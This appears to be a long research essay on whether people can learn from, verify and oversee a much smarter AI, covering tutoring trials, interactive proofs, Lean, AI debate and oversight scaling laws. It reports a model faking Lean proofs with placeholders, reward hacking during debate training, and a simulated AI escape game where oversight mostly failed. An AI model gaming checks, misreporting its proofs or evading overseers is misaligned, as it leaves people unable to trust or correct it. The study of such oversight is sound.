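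Calculus is a good example of how much explanation can shorten the time it takes to learn a subject. Newton developed his version in the 1660s but showed it to few people. Leibniz published his in 1684, in a paper that even good mathematicians found hard to follow, and the first textbook came out in 1696. Leibniz's notation turned problems that had each needed an ingenious argument into routine steps. Mathematicians spent much of the nineteenth century giving the subject firm logical foundations. Teenagers now learn the basics at school in a year or two.

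General relativity took about three generations to reach undergraduates. Einstein completed the theory in 1915, but for decades few physicists worked on it. Interest revived around 1960, when physicists developed clearer geometric methods and astronomers began to find objects that couldn't be explained without the theory. Undergraduate textbooks followed, including Bernard Schutz's in 1985 and James Hartle's in 2003. Hartle's introduces black holes and other examples before the full mathematics.

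Students of calculus and relativity had to wait for someone to invent better notation or a better order of topics, which a superintelligence might supply at once. But undergraduates learn only the core of these subjects, and reaching research level still takes years. We also remember calculus and relativity partly because they became teachable. Subjects that nobody managed to simplify stayed with specialists, so these two examples probably make simplifying a subject look easier than it usually is.

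### Proofs that took years to absorb

Even experts can need years to absorb a new proof. The four colour theorem is the claim that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases, which a computer took more than a thousand hours to check.

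Many mathematicians were uneasy because nobody could go through all the cases by hand. Another team cut the number of cases to 633 in the 1990s, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that a computer checks in full. That settled any doubt that the theorem was true, but mathematicians still had no proof that a person could work through without a computer.

The classification of finite simple groups was hard to absorb mainly because of its length. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. About a hundred mathematicians worked out the full list, mostly between the 1950s and the early 1980s, in papers totaling more than 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but one part had a serious gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled it in 2004 with more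 than 1,200 pages.

By then Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had started a second-generation proof, which reorganises the argument and removes repetition. They wanted to finish it while people who understood the original were still around. The first volume appeared in 1994 and the tenth in 2023, and the whole proof should be about 5,000 pages long. So decades of work by leading experts will have shortened the proof by a half or two-thirds. Learning time may have fallen by more than the page count, but this reduction is far smaller than the hundredfold compression in the example.

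A computer can check such work without making it easier to learn. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists theorems that have complete formal proofs, including the four colour theorem and the Feit–Thompson theorem, an early step in the classification of finite simple groups.

Mathematicians absorbed Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture much faster. He posted three papers in 2002 and 2003, and by the middle of 2006 three teams had written out the details. It took that long mostly because he had only sketched many of the arguments. Some people were prepared to follow the proof because it built on Hamilton's earlier work. According to an essay in Inference (2019), experts could see how novel his ideas were even before anyone had vetted the proof.

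Shinichi Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture had a very different reception. The conjecture concerns the prime factors of whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *a* + *b* = *c*. In August 2012 Mochizuki posted four papers that claimed to prove it with a theory he had developed alone. Experts had to learn the theory before they could judge it, and after several years most still couldn't say whether the proof was correct.

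In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix concluded that a step in Mochizuki's argument was wrong. Mochizuki rejected their criticism, and a journal based at his institute published the papers in 2021. In *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit writes that most mathematicians lost interest after 2018 and that the remaining supporters are a small group in Kyoto and Nottingham. In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) describes first steps towards translating the theory into Lean, which he presents as a way to communicate it.

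For about six years, then, most experts could not tell whether the proof was wrong or they had failed to understand it. People learning from a superintelligence could end up in the same position. They might find it even harder to tell, because they would have good reason to assume that the machine was right and that they hadn't studied enough.

These examples suggest that people absorb a result fairly quickly if it builds on methods that some of them already know, even if the original paper is hard to read. A result that is extremely long, or that depends on an entirely new theory, can take decades to absorb. Most of the machine proofs that people had followed by 2026 were of the easier kind. For example, OpenAI's answer to Erdős's question about unit distances combined existing theories.

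### Whether AI tutors shorten the process

AI tutors could help each specialist learn faster. If they doubled the rate of learning, the twenty specialists in the example would clear the backlog in three years and four months. Ten specialists, who would never catch up without the tutors, would clear it in ten years.

Recent randomised trials of AI in teaching have found clear benefits, though none measured how much sooner a student could reach the front of a field. In the largest, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), researchers helped university teachers design AI tools for their own classes. Many of the tools asked students questions or gave hints before offering an answer. The researchers randomly chose which classes would get the tools immediately and which would wait a term, then compared results on exams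 that students took without AI.

The tools raised exam scores by 0.32 standard deviations across 7,200 students, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. The true effect could plausibly be from 0.06 to 0.59 standard deviations. Most of the courses were in applied science and mathematics. The trial was too small to show which tools had helped.

Human experts may have little advantage over AI as tutors, at least in short sessions on familiar material. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared an hour of AI tutoring, an hour of human tutoring and no tutoring among 2,383 people tested on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. AI tutoring raised scores by about six percentage points compared with no tutoring, or one or two extra correct answers out of 27. Overall, the AI tutors did about as well as the human experts, although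 the results for the verbal section were less conclusive. One of the AI tutors that matched the humans cost 918 times less per percentage point gained.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reported on a smaller British trial with 165 secondary-school students. Students who had help from a tutoring model solved 66.2 percent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 percent for students who had only human tutors.

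Northcutt and colleagues suggest that AI tutoring could start a cycle they call recursive human self-improvement. People who learned more would be better at using and building teaching tools, which would help them learn still more. So far the trial supports only the first step, that the tools improve people's abilities.

All three trials taught material that many people already understood. The closest experiment to learning from a superintelligence is probably the one in which four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's chess concepts, but it was far too small to estimate a rate of learning. Park also doubts that lectures, books and AI tutors can replace years of training under experienced mathematicians, since nobody would attempt open-heart surgery after only watching videos of it. This comparison may underrate AI tutors, which, unlike videos, can set problems and respond to mistakes. But there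 is little evidence yet that they can take someone from an undergraduate course to original research.

The low cost may matter more than the quality of the teaching. Many talented people never have access to a research university, and cheap tutoring could let some of them become specialists. In the example, doubling the number of specialists helps exactly as much as doubling their speed, if they can divide up the work.

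### Losing the ability to learn

AI can also weaken the skills people would need to catch up. Liu, Christian and colleagues tested this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). They had some people solve 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant and others solve them alone, then removed the assistant without warning and set everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent for people who had worked alone. The AI users also skipped more problems.

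Those figures probably exaggerate the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved too few of the early problems, and the assistant could help weak participants avoid exclusion. In a second experiment, they used a short test beforehand to decide whom to exclude, and the difference was smaller, at 71 percent versus 77 percent. That is still a noticeable loss after a session of about 15 minutes.

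How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, almost the same as people who had no AI. People chose how to use it, so some of this difference may reflect motivation. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked AI for help did worse once it was gone, and those who had put more effort into solving puzzles themselves improved more.

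*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes evidence from schools and hospitals. High-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted AI later did worse without it than students who had never had it. A version designed as a tutor largely prevented this. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of cases before their hospitals introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain some or all of that decline.

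So AI seems to help people learn when they still do the thinking, and to harm their skills when it does the thinking for them. Teachers can design tools that withhold the answer, but most people outside a classroom want the answer. A company that can get a correct design from a machine in a minute has little reason to pay twenty people to spend ten years learning why it works. Catching up would probably need public money, or rules that require someone to understand the machine's results.

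Park reports that in 2026 George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics, and that Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half. Budget cuts explain much of this, but Park thinks the idea that machines can now do mathematics has contributed. In the example, losing half of the twenty specialists would mean that people never catch up.

### If people could enhance their brains

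The prospects would change if people's abilities could be enhanced. One person who learned twenty times as fast as normal could clear the backlog in ten years and, unlike any of the twenty specialists, would know all of it. A larger working memory might also help people understand results they can't divide into parts.

Genetic enhancement would be slow because it would mainly benefit people not yet born. If they needed 25 years to grow up and train, the machine would have added 250 learner-years of material to the original 100 by then. Brain implants could work sooner, and a superintelligence might help design them, but the same advances could also make the machine faster.

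Enhancement might also leave most people no better able to follow the machine. If only a few thousand people had the implants, everyone else would depend on them to explain the machine's work, and might find their explanations just as hard to follow.

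## Checking answers that one could not have found

People who can't learn everything a machine has found may still be able to tell whether its answers are right. Suppose you have to find two whole numbers larger than 1 whose product is 8,051. If you try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and the other primes in order, you will succeed on the 23rd attempt. But if somebody tells you that the answer is 83 × 97, you can confirm it with one multiplication. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, imagines a much larger case, in which someone has to recover two 1,000-digit primes from their product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second.

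Multiplying the factors would reveal a wrong answer from a superintelligence as easily as one from a schoolchild, so this kind of check works even if the gap in understanding is qualitative.

### Problems with answers that are easy to check

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the work grows with the square of the size, for example, doubling the size quadruples the work. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the everyday example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle means trying many candidates but anyone can check a completed grid. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

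A "no" can be harder to prove than a "yes". If a salesman asks whether he can visit twenty towns in under 1,000 kilometres, a machine can easily prove that he can by showing him a short enough route. But if no such route exists, there may be no short proof of this that the machine could give him.

### Questioning a stronger mind

A checker who can ask questions can confirm much more. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He shows her the balls, hides them behind his back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. Then he shows them to her again and asks whether he did. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. If she is right all twenty times, he can be confident that the balls differ in a way he will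 never see.

This is a simple *interactive proof*, in which a checker with limited abilities questions a much stronger prover. More powerful versions use algebra. Suppose a machine has to add up the values of a formula for every combination of 0s and 1s. The formula 2*x* + 3*xy* + *y* has four combinations, with values of 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the total is 9. If the machine claims that it is 10, the checker can expose the error without doing the sum:

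1. The checker asks for the total over both values of *y*, written as a formula in *x*. The correct answer is 7*x* + 1, and its values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 add up to 9. The machine needs them to add up to 10, so it has to send something false, such as 6*x* + 2.
2. The checker picks a random value for *x*, say 5. The machine's formula gives 32, though the true value is 36, so the machine now has to defend 32.
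3. The checker asks for the original formula with *x* set to 5. It is 16*y* + 10, and its values at *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 add up to 36. The machine needs 32, so it sends 12*y* + 10.
4. The checker picks a random value for *y*, say 7. The machine's formula gives 94. The checker puts *x* = 5 and *y* = 7 into the original formula and gets 122, so the claim was false.

Each false answer forces the machine to give another, until it gives one that the checker can test with a single calculation. The machine could have avoided being caught only if the checker had happened to pick a number at which the false formula and the true one agree, which in the first round was 1.

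Four values are easy to add up, but a formula with 100 unknowns has more than 10<sup>30</sup> combinations. The checker would still need only 100 rounds. Formulas for hard problems contain higher powers, so the machine would have to send curves, and two different curves can cross at several points. If they can cross at up to three points and the checker picks from a billion numbers, a false total has less than one chance in three million of passing all 100 rounds.

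In 1990 the computer scientist Adi Shamir extended this method to prove the theorem IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of yes-or-no problems whose answers a quick checker can confirm by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Shamir proved that the two sets are the same. They include every problem in NP, and the prover can establish a "no" as well as a "yes", so it could convince the salesman that no shorter route exists. They also include the problem of working out which player can force a win at the game Hex on a board of any size.

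The theorem assumes that the checker can make random choices that the prover can't predict, does every calculation correctly, and accepts a tiny risk of error. The question must also have an exact mathematical form. The theorem gives the prover unlimited computing power, so a real superintelligence might be unable to find the answer or produce the proof. That would make the method less useful, but it wouldn't make a false claim more likely to pass.

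### What a proof checker guarantees

People don't have to trust a machine that writes a complete proof in the proof-checking language Lean, because a small core program confirms that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. If that program has no bugs, any proof it accepts establishes its conclusion. People can therefore check Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without reading its 13 million lines, but they do have to read the statement of the theorem, the definitions it uses and any assumptions the proof leaves unproved.

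Mistakes there are easy to make. Suppose an engineer asks a machine to prove that a town's water tank can always meet demand. The machine defines the water left over as the amount stored minus the amount used, with both as whole numbers from zero up, and proves that the result is never negative. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for numbers of that type, so the proof is valid but would also hold for a tank that ran dry every afternoon.

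Something similar happened when an AI system tried and failed to translate the unit distance proof into Lean. Park reports that it filled the gaps with placeholders that Lean accepted although they proved nothing. Park still wants developers to make AI systems put the claims behind important decisions into a form that a computer can check, so that independent experts can test them without relying on the system's own account. But a valid proof can start from false premises or answer a badly specified question. For example, a proof that a bridge will stand depends on its assumptions about the steel and the traffic.

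### Debate between AI systems

Most questions about bridges, medicines or laws have no exact mathematical form. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *AI debate* as a way for people to judge difficult answers to such questions. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite sides, and a person decides who is right. They hoped that each debater would find the weakest point in the other's case and keep narrowing the dispute until it depended on something the judge could check.

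*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI system has written a large change to a company's software and another says that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first traces through the function to defend it, and the second replies that one step relies on a library that doesn't behave as claimed. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second answers that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version the company runs, and doesn't need to understand the rest of the code.

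In theory, a debate can reduce a huge problem to a very small check. If the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge is a quick computer, debate can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, the same problems an interactive proof can settle. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how much of the debate the judge has to read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to a step that is wrong. The judge needs to read only about 23 binary digits for a circuit with a million logic gates, and about 43 for a circuit with a trillion.

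But real debaters have limited power, and a debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. The researcher Beth Barnes called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains one. Her opponent, Bob, can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, so he knows that one of Alice's ten claims is false but not which one. If the rules make him pick one to challenge, he will probably pick a true one and lose.

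In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover-estimator debate, Bob gives each of Alice's claims a probability of being true, and doesn't have to find the flaw himself. Alice earns points only by picking one of his probabilities and correctly saying whether it is too high or too low. If he gives each range 90 percent, Alice can pick one and say that 90 is too low. She gains 10 points each of the nine times in ten that she is right, but loses 90 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can still say that her main claim is almost certainly false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that stop a dishonest Alice from gaining much on average, with effort comparable to hers.

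The disadvantage is that some correct arguments lose too. Suppose an honest argument has 100 steps and fails if any step is wrong. Bob can give each step a 99 percent chance of being right, and if the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37 percent chance. Alice can correct any single estimate by only one percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for honest arguments that are *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't greatly change the conclusion. They suggest using Lean for mathematical claims, which are often unstable, and debate for conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence. An earlier version of their paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three of them found and corrected the error, and the revised version came out in July 2026.

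*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules for the same kinds of argument. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 90 papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that 60 do. If the claim is false, at most 45 papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least 15 of the 60. Bob can pick one of the 60 at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error. After 20 independent picks, the chance that he has missed every error is at most about 0.3 percent. If Alice said that only 46 papers supported the claim, a single error could make it false, and Bob might have to check all 46 to find it. Under the new rules, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is this sensitive to error.

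These rules work for each individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate works only on average. Each debater also does best by being honest, whatever the other does. But Li and colleagues prove that no rules can do fundamentally better as long as the human judge is treated as a black box that answers questions. All these results assume that the judge gets the last, simplest question right.

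### Experiments with debate

Experiments on debate up to 2024 gave mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes them. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, according to this summary, but it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Judging a superintelligence's answers would often be like the second case, because people could have all its evidence and still not see what followed from it.

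In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave AI judges all the information. A stronger model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's performance in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. In one of the pairs where the critic helped, the judge could solve only 12.5 percent of the puzzles itself, while the model it was judging solved 62.5 percent.

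Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to take the critic's objections on trust and check less itself. Further rounds of argument added nothing, so a single independent criticism seems to have provided almost all the benefit. The study had only five pairs, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

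Debate may also help during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition mathematics by rewarding it when a weaker AI judge approved its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent before falling. When a critic argued against each answer, accuracy reached 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent. The critic helped only when the researchers limited the length of its arguments. Otherwise it soon won nearly every debate, even when the answer was right.

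The gap in ability between judge and model was small in this experiment, since the judge could solve about 67 percent of the problems alone. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the two models had similar designs and training, and that debate between people and a superhuman system might fail in different ways.

Carro and colleagues tested human judges on scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the subject. After the debate, the share who chose correctly rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Advice from a single AI, which might argue for either statement, made no significant difference.

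Guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6 percent is a clear improvement but too low to rely on for important decisions. Combining several people's votes, with more weight given to more confident voters, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. Discussing the debate with other participants had no effect. People who were highly confident after a debate were right about three-quarters of the time, so confidence was some guide to accuracy. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. Debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse, though that could have been chance.

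### Oversight and the size of the gap

The judges in these experiments were weaker than the debaters, but the size of the gap depended on which models were available. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the size of that gap affects oversight, in which people or other AI systems judge an AI system's answers or actions. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or resist a "Houdini". In the debate game, the judge was the Guard and the debaters were Houdinis. The other games were the party game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape from a company.

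The researchers used the results to give each model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. They compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. They assumed that as general ability increases, skill at a game stays flat until a model has the minimum ability to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model plays as well as anyone could.

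Engels and colleagues also modelled oversight in stages, in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the overseer of the next. Every stage has to succeed. If each of five stages had a 95 percent chance, the whole chain would have a 77 percent chance. They calculated the best number of stages for each game and estimated how often oversight would succeed if the final system was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability:

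| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

At this gap, debate was hardly better than chance, although it looks by far the best of the four games, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50 percent of the time. The estimates for all four games fall as the gap grows. More encouragingly, judges in the debate game improved with general ability, while debaters became hardly any better at winning.

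These numbers shouldn't be applied directly to people and a superintelligence. The games were simple, the models deceived only because they were instructed to, and Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, which is not quite the same as ability. But the general pattern suggests why it matters whether a superintelligence's lead is modest or qualitative. If the lead is modest, people or the systems they trust may be on the rising part of the line, where better training and tools make them better overseers. If it is qualitative, people may be below the minimum ability needed to judge some plans, and training would make no difference. They could still oversee work that has an upper limit on skill or an exact test, such as multiplication, where greater intelligence doesn't make a wrong answer easier to disguise.

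### Plans with delayed or hidden effects

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that checking is generally easy enough for people to delegate difficult work to AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he says that this may be the main source of his disagreements with Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate. Wentworth expects that if he thoroughly researched any ordinary thing in his house, such as the keyboard or the refrigerator, he would find some way it could have been better that he had never noticed. Millions of people buy such things and use them every day without noticing most of their faults.

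On this view, factoring and sudoku are misleading examples because they belong to NP, which computer scientists defined as the class of problems whose answers are easy to check. In other cases, doing can be easier than checking. Anyone can write a program that stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. Similarly, a careful programmer can avoid the features of a language that cause security problems, while someone inspecting another person's code has to check whatever features its author used. A person who doesn't know a subject may also not know which questions to ask.

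The difficulty is greatest for plans whose effects are delayed or hard to see. In the earlier example of a machine that recommends releasing genetically altered mosquitoes, a debate could show that the machine had misread a paper about mosquito genes. But if the main danger is that another insect will spread a worse disease fifteen years later, the judge may have no way to settle the matter by looking something up today. The judge would then have to guess, and the theorems about debate don't cover that case.

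One reply is that checking only has to be easier than doing. You might miss a fault in a refrigerator, but you would find it much harder to build a better one yourself. This is a good reason to accept help from a machine whose mistakes would be tolerable. It is less reassuring if a single hidden fault could be disastrous, because then people need to know that the machine's plan is safe, not just better than their own.

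Another reply is that people can refuse whatever they can't check. Someone who can't tell whether a program will ever stop can ask for a simpler one. People could likewise ask for a plan that works in small, reversible steps, with clear signs of failure at each one. They might release the mosquitoes on one island first. But they would have to give up some good plans that nobody could make checkable, and a two-year trial would miss a failure that took fifteen years to appear. They would also have to keep refusing plans they couldn't check while rivals accepted them.

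AI systems can also help people check. The alignment researcher Jan Leike says in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that it is much easier to judge whether something is a bug once a model has pointed it out than to find the bug yourself. The experiments with critics support this, at least for code and logic puzzles. But rejecting a false alarm only deals with a problem that somebody raised, and a plan may have important properties that neither the person nor the critic thinks to examine.

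Help from AI can also make people feel that they have checked a plan when they haven't. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines safety cases, the documents that companies use to argue that a system is safe. Writing a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but AI can now produce one that looks coherent even if nobody understands it. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision makers should have to explain the argument, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it, and should list what they do not grasp. They have designed tests for this but have not yet tried them on real decision makers.

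Wentworth's objection seems right for some of the decisions that matter most, but it applies much less to mathematics, code, and any engineering that people can test in stages. People could supervise a superintelligence well in one field and badly in another, even if its lead over them were the same in both.

### Whether people improve a stronger system's decisions

People who check an AI system's work can add errors as well as fix them. Suppose the system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 900 right, and a person overrules it 100 times. If 60 of those decisions were mistakes, the person fixes 60 and spoils 40, which brings the total right to 920. If only 20 were mistakes, the total falls to 840. To improve the results, the person doesn't have to be as accurate as the system overall, but must be able to tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

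*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI working together did significantly worse than whichever was better alone. Working together tended to hurt performance when the task was to make a decision, and to improve it when the task was to create something, such as a piece of text. Combinations also did better when people were more accurate than the AI. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person usually made the result worse.

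These experiments predate current AI systems, and most used simple arrangements, such as letting a person decide after seeing the AI's recommendation. Their results also don't mean that people added nothing. A person and an AI together can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone.

A later study of medical diagnosis found that people could improve the result when each doctor and each AI model contributed an opinion, without any one person having to decide when to overrule a machine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that included both doctors and models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models made different kinds of mistakes, which partly cancelled out.

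This benefit depends on the two sides being fairly close in accuracy. Suppose three people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote will be right about 90 percent of the time. Now suppose an AI system is right 99 percent of the time and one person is right 80 percent of the time. In 1,000 questions they will disagree on about 206, and the person will be right on only eight of those. Someone who always overruled the system would fix eight mistakes and make 198 new ones. A person who can test the answers, for example with a proof checker or by following up a critic's objection, might find the eight.

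## Having a say in decisions one does not fully understand

A person who loses nearly every factual disagreement with a machine may still be able to contribute to a decision, because decisions also depend on what people want. A transport planner can know far more about traffic than the residents do and still need to ask them whether a quicker drive is worth losing the park. Conitzer asks what this kind of guidance could achieve if the machine surpassed us as far as we surpass ants. In his fictional memoirs, humans serve ants and faithfully do whatever the ants manage to ask. He assumes that the humans obey, so anything that goes wrong results from the instructions.

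### Seven ways for ants to guide people

In the first memoir, the humans have the fixed tasks of building bridges for the colony and spearing anteaters. When ants start dying in large numbers, the humans don't know what to do and aren't especially troubled, since nobody asked them to learn about disease. The ants could list only tasks that they had the concepts for. People's lists would have gaps too, but people could fill them later if the machine's understanding was only modestly ahead of theirs. In the early 1850s, many officials in London believed that foul air caused cholera, so they might have asked a helpful machine to get rid of smells. By the late 1860s, most of them accepted that the disease spread through water and would have asked for something better.

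Rewards are more flexible than tasks, because whoever wants the reward can look for new ways to earn it. But they also lead to the anteater farms, which the humans run for the pleasure of the kill. Conitzer notes that people could have foreseen the problem in the usual stories about badly chosen rewards, such as the machine that turns everything into paperclips, while the ants never could have foreseen theirs. Such mistakes could happen even if the gap in understanding were modest, since people make them with one another. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for every rat's tail, and people began breeding rats for the money. The officials soon noticed live rats without tails. When they discovered the breeding, they could easily understand the problem, and they stopped paying.

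The humans in the third memoir may study whatever they like in their free time but must go on acting as before, so they identify the fungus that is killing the ants and do nothing about it. Something similar could happen if people trained a machine only to copy demonstrations, or banned it from acting on theories they couldn't follow. Such a ban would be permanent for ants, who could never learn the theory, but under a modest gap it would last only until somebody had learned it. That delay is tolerable only if somebody learns the theory before a threat like the fungus does its damage.

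Next, the humans may only give advice. They can tell the ants where to find food and where predators are, although some ants can't escape even with a warning, but they can't explain infectious disease. Conitzer has in mind proposals such as Scientist AI, a system designed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to answer questions without acting in the world. People could use advice far better than ants can, since they have laboratories and factories. But if a factory makes whatever molecule the machine recommends because the last ten worked, the machine has in effect made the decision.

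In the fifth memoir, the humans may act on their own theories, but only in ways that the ants would recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from the colony but cannot make an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. Conitzer adds that the rule might not even prevent abuse, because the humans could steer ants towards an anteater to enjoy killing the anteater at the last moment. People would recognise many more actions than ants do, and they could learn to recognise new ones if the gap between them and a superintelligence were modest. The risk of abuse would remain, though, because a harmful plan can consist entirely of familiar actions that look ordinary one at a time, such as buying land, signing contracts and sending emails.

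Another approach is to protect a few "sacred" concepts and leave everything else open. The humans may not alter the Ant Hill or move the ants off the Earth, but they fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to keep the ants safe. The ants don't know what a planet is, but Conitzer suspects they might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different hills, which the rule forbids. A sacred concept may also refer to nothing real, as when people care about what happens to ghosts. People who understood the alternatives could amend the rule, as countries amend constitutions, but they would first have to agree on who was entitled to do so.

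In the last memoir, the humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Members of the Council disagree, and nobody can ask the ants. Conitzer doubts that the question has a meaning, since an ant that could understand it would no longer be much like an ant. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

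If the gap in understanding were modest, people could test a machine's guesses about what they would choose if they understood more. The machine could predict what a group of volunteers would choose after studying a question for a year, then teach them and compare their choice with its prediction. The year of study might change what the volunteers care about, and their neighbours might not want them as representatives. Even so, the guess would be about real people, who could object to it.

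Conitzer finds none of the seven arrangements completely satisfactory, though he allows that people might settle for some of them and miss the opportunities those arrangements rule out. If the gap is modest, most of the failures are delays or mistakes that people can correct once they have learned enough, but they are still dangerous when the harm comes before then.

### Facts from machines, values from people

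One way to divide the work is for machines to supply the facts and people the values. Machines would predict the result of each option, and people would choose the result they prefer.

Medicine already works somewhat like this. In 1981 the physician Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked 37 healthy firefighters and executives to choose between two treatments for cancer of the larynx. Surgery offered a better chance of survival but would take away normal speech, which radiation would preserve. About one in five would have accepted the lower chance of survival to keep their voices. Even a doctor who knew everything about the larynx could not have said which volunteers were right, because they wanted different things.

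One objection is that people have to understand an option before they can value it. The volunteers could imagine losing their voices, but a machine might offer to change society in a way people had no concept of. They could then no more have an opinion about the change than an ant can about near-light-speed travel.

A defender can answer that patients and voters constantly choose among options they understand only through experts. A patient doesn't need to know how an anaesthetic works to prefer an operation without pain. The patient can choose because the expert can describe the results in terms of things the patient already cares about, such as pain, years of life, or being able to work. This answer holds even if the gap in understanding is qualitative, as long as the results affect people's lives in ways they can recognise. It fails for options that matter because of something people cannot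 grasp at all.

Deciding from a description also gives a lot of power to whoever writes it. In 1982 McNeil and colleagues gave people, including doctors, statistics about surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the figures described the chance of surviving, 18 percent chose radiation, compared with 44 percent when the same figures were presented as the chance of dying. A machine could influence such a choice without lying, and it would probably have thousands of other wordings to pick from.

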